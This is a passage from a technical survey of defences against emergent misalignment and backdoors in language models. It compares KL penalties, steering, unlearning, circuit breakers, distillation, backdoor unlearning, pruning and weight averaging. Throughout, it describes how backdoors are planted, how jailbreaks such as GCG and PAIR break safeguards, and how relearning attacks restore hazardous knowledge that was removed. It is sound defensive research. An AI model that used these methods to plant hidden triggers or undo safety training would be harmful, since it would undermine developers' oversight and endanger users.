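These figures come from single training runs. Kaczér and colleagues also chose the strength of each defence partly by measuring how much emergent misalignment remained in the smaller model. A developer could not measure an unknown flaw in this way, and so might choose too weak a setting.

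### What the defences cost

The next table gives several measures of side effects. The first is how often the smaller model showed the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on. A high score is good, because that behaviour stands in for whatever the developer wanted to teach. The second is the percentage of incoherent answers to the general questions. Both are averages over the four datasets.

The other columns show accuracy on harmless tasks. In one, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Another consisted of questions in Faroese, a language the models had probably seen little of. In the last, a 3-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning, starting from 66.3% accuracy.

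| Defence | Narrow behaviour (%) | Incoherent (%) | Swapped symbols (%) | Faroese (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random safety data | 35.5 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
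| Selected safety data, without refusals | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 | 40.3 | Not reported |

With the KL penalty, the model could not learn the swapped symbols at all. The original model is very confident about what a plus sign means, so the penalty for learning a different meaning is high. The penalty did no harm on Faroese, however, which suggests it mainly obstructs tasks that contradict what the model has already learned.

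In reinforcement learning, preventive steering at the strength used elsewhere made the model worse at mathematics, and at a fifth of that strength the model learned nothing. Mixing in selected safety data gave the best balance of results, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend it. All the defences take little compute. Preventive steering takes less than an hour on one graphics processor to prepare, and selecting safety data requires running the aligned and misaligned models once over the candidate examples.

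Safety data can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. The good examples came after the bad training rather than during it, but it would still be wise to match the length of mixed-in safety data to that of the other training data.

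### Effects on other flaws

A defence aimed at one trait can change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples of either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy, and used preventive steering against that trait. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests.

Steering against hallucination affected compliance with harmful requests more than it affected hallucination. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score was still 77.3%. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In a Llama model, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one set of harmful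 requests and fell slightly on another. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both effects.

Some evidence suggests that inoculating a model against one flaw can also reduce related flaws. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. Inoculating models against misuse or rogue behaviour also made them less misaligned after fine-tuning on risky advice. When the inoculation combined several kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment on questions outside the fine-tuning subject was 17%, compared with 41% without inoculation.

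### Whether a weight penalty favours broad misbehaviour

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of weight penalties. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the finding, a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it would need to become misaligned on one subject only. This makes some sense, since a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to tell medicine apart from everything else.

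A penalty on weight changes could then favour the broad kind. Consider three possible outcomes of fine-tuning, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Task loss | Squared weight change | Total loss, λ = 0 | Total loss, λ = 0.05 | Total loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Narrow misalignment | 0.20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.20 |

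Without a penalty for changing the model, the narrow outcome has the lowest loss, but a weak penalty gives the broad outcome the lowest loss instead. A strong penalty prevents the broad misalignment only by also preventing the model from learning the task.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found something similar with hidden preferences. They told one model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning on 25,800 sequences, and 87% of the time with the most restricted kind of LoRA adapter, which can change the weights in far fewer ways. Adding a weight penalty to a much larger adapter also strengthened the preference.

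In a setup where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a stronger KL penalty made a hidden preference for owls more likely to spread. However, a favourite animal is much simpler than emergent misalignment, and for each setup the researchers reported results from the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. The results show that limiting change can make a hidden trait spread more, but not how often this would happen in practice.

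Drake and Eberstadt measured emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. When they trained it with a small LoRA adapter, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. But they attribute the difference to the form of the weight changes, not their overall size, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced plenty of misalignment. A plain weight penalty could therefore make emergent misalignment worse, but this is not proven.

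The KL penalty has worked better here, perhaps because it applies to behaviour directly. According to Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues used it to train models that were misaligned only on a narrow subject.

### When the penalty ends

Kaczér and colleagues report that in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, this protection was lost after a little more training without the KL penalty, and the misalignment spread to other subjects. If broad misalignment is easier to reach and more stable than narrow misalignment, ordinary training will tend to move the model towards it once the penalty is removed. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can apply the penalty every time, but anyone who downloads the weights can train without it.

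Keeping a constraint in place may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that is more selective than LDIFS. The method identifies a few internal features that control emergent misalignment and discourages changes that strengthen them during fine-tuning. It reduced misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through features or layers that the method had left unconstrained.

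## Unlearning after training

Limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model helps only if the developer trusts the model they start from. If that model already has knowledge it should not have, the developer can try to remove the knowledge from the finished weights, which takes much less compute than filtering the data and training again. They need a forget set, text containing the unwanted material, and a retain set, text the model should still handle well. Unlearned models do well in ordinary tests, but the knowledge often returns after a little fine-tuning. Distilling the unlearned model into a new one makes relearning much slower. Unlearning also requires the developer to name what the model should lose, although a 2026 experiment suggests that unlearning one backdoor can weaken others that nobody has named.

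### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent reverses the direction on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

Here η is the size of the training step. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) used this method on passages that models might have memorised, such as private information. Larger models forgot the chosen passages with little or no damage to their general ability. Removing a whole subject is harder, because text about virology shares most of its words and grammar with other text. Gradient difference therefore adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by α:

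L = −L_forget + αL_retain

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the training never reaches a natural end.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and then tried to remove its Korean. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. A model that gave all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. The unlearned model's loss on Korean was far higher, which is possible only if it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Gradient ascent thus trains a model to avoid the right answer rather than to lose the ability to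 predict it.

A variant called MaxEnt trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on the forget set. In the same experiment, it raised the loss on Korean to 12.4, close to the loss from random guessing, but raised the loss on English only to 4.99.

Gradient ascent can also be hard to control. In another test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. With a step size of 7 millionths, accuracy on multiplication and division hardly changed, at 83%. With 8 millionths, it fell to 1.5%. With 20 millionths, accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, to 18%.

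### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's activations instead of directly penalising its answers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

L = ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h_0(x_R)‖²,

averaged over forget examples x_F and retain examples x_R. The activations at one chosen layer are h in the model being trained and h_0 in a frozen copy of the original. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u of length 1 and a number c that sets how far to push. The loss then pulls the activations on all forget text towards the same meaningless point, cu, and holds those on retain text where they were.

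The later layers receive almost the same input whatever the forget text was about. Dang and colleagues show that this makes the model's scores for the next token more random, so it answers with errors or nonsense. They also find that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where activations are often larger than c and the forget loss does not converge. Scaling c to the size of the activations made the method work at most layers.

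Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. They also describe CUT, a method similar to RMU. CUT uses the difference between the model's activations when it is told it is a novice at a subject and when it is told it is an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction. The forget sets were research papers and computer code, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The researchers did not train on the test questions, so the unlearning had to extend to facts outside the questions' wording. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, where guessing gives 25%.

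| Model | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The small overall fall in general knowledge includes larger losses in neighbouring subjects. The unlearned Zephyr model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security, which is useful to doctors and computer security defenders.

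Li and colleagues also attacked the larger model with a program that searches for text to add to a prompt, using one biology question and one hacking question. The program got the original model to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations picked out the right answers only slightly more often than guessing would. Both results suggested that the knowledge was gone, but neither test changed the model's weights.

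### Circuit breaking

Unlike RMU, which targets a subject, circuit breaking targets a kind of output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful instructions, whatever the prompt. If training scrambles those states, the developer does not have to predict the prompt.

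Their main version compares activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a harmful example x_s and a harmless one x_r, the losses are

L_s = max(0, cos(h(x_s), h_0(x_s)))

L_r = ‖h(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖

Minimising L_s turns the activations on harmful text until they have nothing in common with the original ones. The maximum stops the training from pushing them further, into the opposite direction. At step t of T, the total loss is

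L = α(1 − t/2T)L_s + α(t/2T)L_r,

so training begins by disrupting harmful states only and ends by giving both aims equal weight. The changes go into a LoRA adapter.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the method needs to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from their harmful examples and trained on the responses alone. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

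They then tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against attacks they had not used in training. They compared it with a Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against GCG, an automated search for text that breaks a model's safeguards. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | Refusal training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Circuit breaking (%) |
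|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Start of the harmful reply supplied | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The adversarially trained model did best on the attack it was trained against and much worse on the other two. Circuit breaking gave more even protection across the three attacks and lowered a conversation score only from 7.60 to 7.53, while the adversarially trained model scored 6.00. The two models also differed in their other fine-tuning, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

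Circuit breaking protects against an unforeseen prompt only if that prompt leads through the states it disrupted. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the circuit-breaker models every time by making a few simple changes to an attack that alters the numbers representing the input tokens. Chatbot users cannot alter those numbers, but the result shows that the models still had the harmful ability. Testers also broke Cygnet, which combined circuit breaking with other methods, soon after its release.

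Gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breaking do not require the developer to guess which prompts would elicit the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, but they do require examples of what to remove, either text about the subject or outputs of the unwanted kind. A developer who knows what a backdoor makes the model do could therefore target it with circuit breaking, even without knowing its trigger. None of these methods can target a behaviour that nobody suspects.

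### Why the knowledge comes back

In relearning tests, most unlearned models regain the abilities that were removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples to restore most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, an unlearning method, had removed.

Deeb and Roger offer a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine the same model trained in a world where the year was 1949. If unlearning has really removed the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two worlds the model came from. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for those afterwards. Removal then means that

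I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't calculate this for a large model, which is why Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others.

The researchers checked that their test can find knowledge that is certainly still present. They taught a model invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on those birth years fell from 98% to 35%, although the first half was untouched. Retraining the model on other birth years quickly brought its accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%.

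Deeb and Roger ran RMU at higher strengths to test whether unlearning fails because the retain loss protects too much of the model. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, the model still recovered most of the removed facts after retraining.

Their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, such as dates, and not for a skill like programming.

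Unlearned knowledge can also return without further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods and recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt. The methods that prevented this tended to disrupt the model's handling of all text.

Newer methods resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, on the biology questions from WMDP. Accuracy was 26% after unlearning and rose to 51% after three passes through the relearning data. With 60 relearning examples, it reached 63%. Adding BECON, a method meant to make relearning difficult, kept accuracy at 26% after the three passes and at 36% with 60 examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that RMU also resists relearning better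 when the unlearning extends to minor components of the activations, which ordinary unlearning may leave intact.

However, a method can make fine-tuning difficult while leaving the knowledge in place, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, with many learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An attacker can do the same search, so a relearning test with a single setting may greatly overstate a repair's strength.

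### Why a fresh copy forgets

If unlearning mainly changes a model's outputs, perhaps the methods do not imitate closely enough a model that never learned the material. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained an "oracle" on English only as an ideal target, then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages. They trained a randomly initialized model the same way. Both models then gave almost exactly the same outputs as the oracle.

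All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The one that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle, which had never learned Korean. The same happened with arithmetic, where the oracle knew only addition and subtraction. Perfect behaviour on the test data therefore did not show that the knowledge was gone.

This can happen in a small model that predicts ŷ = gkx, where k is stored knowledge and g is a gate that lets the knowledge affect the output. The unwanted fact is that x = 1 should give y = 1. Unlearning that only closes the gate leaves g = 0 and k = 1. A fresh student that has learned to output almost nothing might have g = k = 0.1. Both models then retrain on the fact with the loss ½(ŷ − y)², and each update subtracts half the gradient.

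| Updates | Prediction with the gate closed | Prediction of the fresh student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The gradient for g is proportional to k, so the gate reopens quickly when there is knowledge behind it. In the fresh student, both weights start small, and each grows slowly until the other has grown. A real network has no single gate, but the same reasoning applies wherever a few changed weights block a large structure that is still intact.

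In practice, no oracle is available, because making one requires training on filtered data from the start. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They applied gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model, then trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to match the unlearned model's next-token probabilities.

The training data still contained Korean, but the teacher's predictions on Korean text were useless. The student copied those predictions instead of learning to predict the words that came next, so it learned almost no Korean. The developer can therefore use the original training data without sorting it. Only the unlearning step needs labels, and in these experiments that step used less than 0.01% of the data.

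To measure relearning, the researchers tried ten learning rates and reported the best result an attacker could have got at each point. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and some of their relearning curves were close to those of models trained on filtered data. The improvement was smallest with RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher had unlearned multiplication and division less completely than the MaxEnt teacher (6.8% accuracy compared with 1.3%), so its student could still pick up some of that ability from it. The RMU teacher had also kept less of its accuracy on addition and subtraction (62% compared with 80%).

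### Damaging the weights before distilling

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The setting α determines how much of the old weights to erase, and β determines how much noise to add. The copy is undamaged when α = 0 and is a new network when α = β = 1. The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had gone through the training data once.

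A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model also took more compute to repair. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. This suggests that the important step is damaging the whole network, so that distillation has to rebuild it from the teacher's visible behaviour.

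At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. That figure covers only training steps and leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher on every example. The bigger saving may be in labelling, since filtering requires a judgement on every document. UNDO still takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, which needs at most a few hundred steps. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one could add unlearning beforehand with little extra compute.

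The results were less impressive on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public model with 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and hacking. They then tried seven relearning attacks, which varied in the training text, its format and length, and whether the attack slightly damaged the weights first. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant, but it also lowered general knowledge by 4.88 percentage points on average. Given that loss, it was only about as good as the other methods they compared.

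The researchers attribute the weaker result on Gemma-2-2B to too little repair. The model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, and they had the resources to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the Korean and arithmetic tests, repair at α = 0.6 had required about 35% and 20% of the original data, respectively. On Gemma, they had to lower α to 0.25, and the general knowledge score still fell from 55% to 49%. It fell to 37% at α = 0.35 and to 25%, the same as guessing, at α = 0.6. A large developer could run a longer repair, but no one has tested whether this would restore the advantage seen in the small models.

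Distillation might also remove flaws that nobody has identified. If the distillation data never contains a backdoor's trigger, the teacher never demonstrates the backdoor, so a student with random weights has no example of it to copy. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and it could fail if the developer reuses poisoned training data, which still contains the triggers. It could also fail because some traits spread through data that seems unrelated to them, as when Feng and colleagues' model picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

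### Unlearning one backdoor at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested more directly whether unlearning can reach a flaw outside the forget set. They worked with two sizes of model from each of three families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each model was to have eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching to French or German
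- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The researchers planted the backdoors by training for 50 steps on web text in which 1% of the examples contained each trigger and its behaviour. Gaperon's developers had already planted its language backdoors during pre-training, so the team added only the other six. Some models did not learn a few of the backdoors well.

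They then unlearned one backdoor at a time, always starting from the model that had all of them. The three-word trigger again appeared in 1% of the training examples, but normal text followed it, so the model learned to ignore it. This took 20 steps of 1,024 examples each, so the model saw the trigger only about 200 times. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

The control run left the backdoors working, so ordinary training on clean text did not remove them. Unlearning a single backdoor often removed others as well. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working after the researchers unlearned the German one or either of the letter-case ones. When unlearning one backdoor removed a second, unlearning the second generally removed the first. General test scores stayed within about a point of the control run's in nearly all cases, so a breakdown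 of the model does not explain why the backdoors disappeared.

In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which was planted after pre-training, also weakened both language backdoors, which dated from pre-training. This result is the closest to a real defence, because unlearning a flaw planted later helped to remove one that was already there.

In the same Llama model, the fixed sentences, "Bob" and "Alice", still appeared after nearly every trigger when the researchers unlearned backdoors from other classes. Unlearning one of the two did not reliably remove the other. In both Gaperon models, the success rate for "Bob" did not change in the runs that targeted other backdoors. Yet unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism, so removing it disturbs parts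 of the model that other backdoors use, while removing those backdoors does not disturb enough of the fixed sentence's mechanism to remove it.

### Measuring how similar two repairs are

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how each repair changed the model's activations. Take the prompts that contain the trigger for backdoor b. For each component ℓ of the network, let d_b(ℓ) be the average distance between its activations before and after unlearning b. Let d_a(ℓ) be the same quantity, on the same prompts, for a model that has unlearned a different backdoor a. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is

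CASD = Σ_ℓ |d_a(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

A low value means that unlearning a changed each component by about as much as unlearning b did. As an invented example, suppose a network has three components, and unlearning French changes them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on a set of French prompts. If unlearning German changes them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same prompts, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. If unlearning "Bob" changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, so unlearning "Bob" would probably affect French less than unlearning German would.

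The researchers calculated the distance throughout each run and compared it with the backdoor's remaining attack success rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together, was 0.88–0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold. In the larger Llama model, the French backdoor kept working until the distance fell far enough, then failed abruptly. Every run that removed it finished with a distance below 300.

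These correlations are probably less impressive than they look. Many of the points are successive steps of the same run, and both quantities tend to fall as a successful run goes on. The correlations also depend somewhat on how the researchers measured the change in each component. For the larger Qwen model, the overall correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 when they used ordinary distance instead of the angle between activations. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two repairs that pushed a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical.

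Developers cannot use the measure to check whether a repair has affected an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires prompts with that backdoor's trigger and a model that has already unlearned the backdoor. Researchers could use it on known backdoors to find which kinds of repair tend to resemble one another.

### Planting backdoors to remove others

Bouger and colleagues propose using this effect as a defence, which they compare to vaccination. A developer would plant backdoors with known triggers during pre-training and later make the model unlearn them, hoping that it also unlearns any an attacker planted. Someone who receives a suspect model could likewise plant new backdoors and remove them. Neither would need to know the attacker's trigger or the behaviour it causes, so this would be one of the few repairs that can work with no information about the flaw.

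The earlier experiment with AI agents also supports the idea, since training away one backdoor removed most of the others. The method is also fairly quick. However, the larger Qwen model's general knowledge score fell from 74.7% to about 70% when the researchers planted the backdoors, and it did not recover afterwards. They attribute the loss to the web text they trained on, not to the backdoors, so better data might avoid it.

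The main doubt is whether an attacker's backdoor would resemble the planted ones. Every trigger in the main experiment was three strange words in the middle of ordinary text, and the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern. To check, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with a row of ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, although unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers point out that this pair had not shown strong transfer before the change, so the test does not settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

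The behaviour a backdoor triggers also affects whether it survives. The backdoors that survived were the ones that produced fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". An attacker is likely to want something specific, such as the malicious command in the poisoning study, which seems closer to a fixed sentence than to a switch into French. An attacker who knows about the defence could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge.

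An unknown backdoor that is unlike every planted one will probably keep working. The developer would see all the planted backdoors disappear and might conclude that the model was clean. To better estimate how unlearning affects unknown backdoors, they could plant several very different kinds, unlearn all but one, and measure how well the remaining kind still works. Repeating this for each kind would show how far the effect of unlearning extends across the kinds they tried. The planted set should include fixed commands, triggers made of ordinary words and triggers that depend on meaning, since eight variations on three strange words would provide little evidence about any of these.

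## Pruning, smoothing and averaging the weights

Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors and then unlearning them, which requires training on text that contains triggers. Several other repairs need only the finished model and a small set of clean examples. They delete neurons, disturb the weights during fine-tuning or average the weights with those of another model, and are meant to break a backdoor before they damage normal behaviour. The best of them reduce attack success rates in image classifiers from nearly 100% to a few percent. But the same method can do well in one study and badly in another, and there is little evidence about language models.

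### Pruning idle neurons

The neurons behind a backdoor may be inactive when the trigger is absent. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used this to decide which neurons to delete. They ran clean inputs through a classifier, measured the average activation of each neuron in one of its later layers, and deleted the neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%.

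Suppose a small classifier has to recognise stop signs, and an attacker wants it to miss any stop sign with a sticker on it. Let s be 1 for a stop sign and 0 for any other sign, and let t be 1 if there is a sticker and 0 if not. The classifier has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, s), b = max(0, t), score = a − 3b

It reports a stop sign if the score is above 0.5.

| Input | a | b | Score | Score without b |
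|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Neuron b is idle on all clean images, so the defender deletes it, and the classifier then recognises the stop sign with the sticker. Fine-tuning on clean images would not have helped. It would never change the weight of −3, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to b, which is zero on every clean image.

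Pruning also worked on three real networks. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser that responded to a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign detector. The rates dropped only after Liu and colleagues deleted 68–82% of the neurons in the layer. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the rate drops, and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers.

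### When a backdoor shares neurons with normal work

An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor into neurons that the model needs. In the small classifier, this could look like:

a = max(0, s − 3t), b = 0, score = a

A clean stop sign still scores 1, but a sticker now switches off neuron a and the score falls to 0. Neuron b is a decoy, and deleting it changes nothing. Deleting neuron a would remove the backdoor, but the network could then no longer recognise stop signs.

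Liu and colleagues built such an attack by pruning a clean network, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restoring the deleted neurons in an idle state. When they pruned the face recogniser again, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Their answer was to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. If the backdoor has its own neurons, pruning removes them. If it shares neurons with normal work, clean inputs activate those neurons, so fine-tuning can change their weights. (The small classifier is too simple to show this, because t is zero on every clean image. In a real network, clean images share some features with the trigger.)

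| Network and backdoor | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Attack success with no repair (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 → 97.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 97.4 → 97.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 → 98.8 | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 98.8 → 98.6 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 → 87.3 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
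| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 82.0 → 87.4 | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The accuracy figures are for fine-pruning. The traffic sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, while the other two attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor because the model already fits that data well, so the gradients are tiny and the weights hardly move. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), ordinary fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a picture blended into the image only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

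Their method, FT-SAM, disturbs the weights at every step and trains the model to work in spite of the disturbance. For weights w, disturbance ε and loss L on clean data, the objective is:

min over w of [ max over ε of L(w + ε) ], subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the inputs. T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so the limit ρ applies to each weight's change relative to its size, and large weights can change more. In practice, the method estimates the worst disturbance from a single gradient g = ∇L(w):

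ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖

If weights of 2 and 0.5 have equal gradients, the disturbance to the larger one is (2/0.5)² = 16 times as great. The method then calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. This favours "flat" solutions, in which moderate changes to the weights do little harm.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this removes backdoors because the neurons that respond most to a trigger tend to have unusually large weights, which let the trigger override the normal evidence. FT-SAM disturbs those weights most and shrinks them. With the blended picture, it reduced the attack's success rate to 4.9%. But they found only a correlation between large weights and backdoors in the attacks they tested, and an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor that doesn't rely on large weights.

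### Averaging several models

A defender can average the weights of several models if they were all fine-tuned from the same original. If nine clean copies of the two-neuron classifier have a weight of 0 where the backdoored one has −3, the average across all ten is −0.3. A stop sign with a sticker then scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the merged classifier recognises it.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When the trigger was a simple patch, the attack on the merged model succeeded 0.2% of the time on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 0.3% of the time on ImageNet100, a set of photographs. The merged model's accuracy was about 90% on CIFAR100 and about 86% on ImageNet100, the same as that of a merge of ten clean models.

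Merging did much less against BadMerging, an attack whose trigger is chosen to exploit weaknesses in the original CLIP model. The attack's success rates after merging were 27% and 84%. All ten models inherit those weaknesses, so adding clean copies doesn't dilute them. When Pawlak and colleagues strengthened the attack by combining several versions of it, the rates rose to 97% and nearly 100%.

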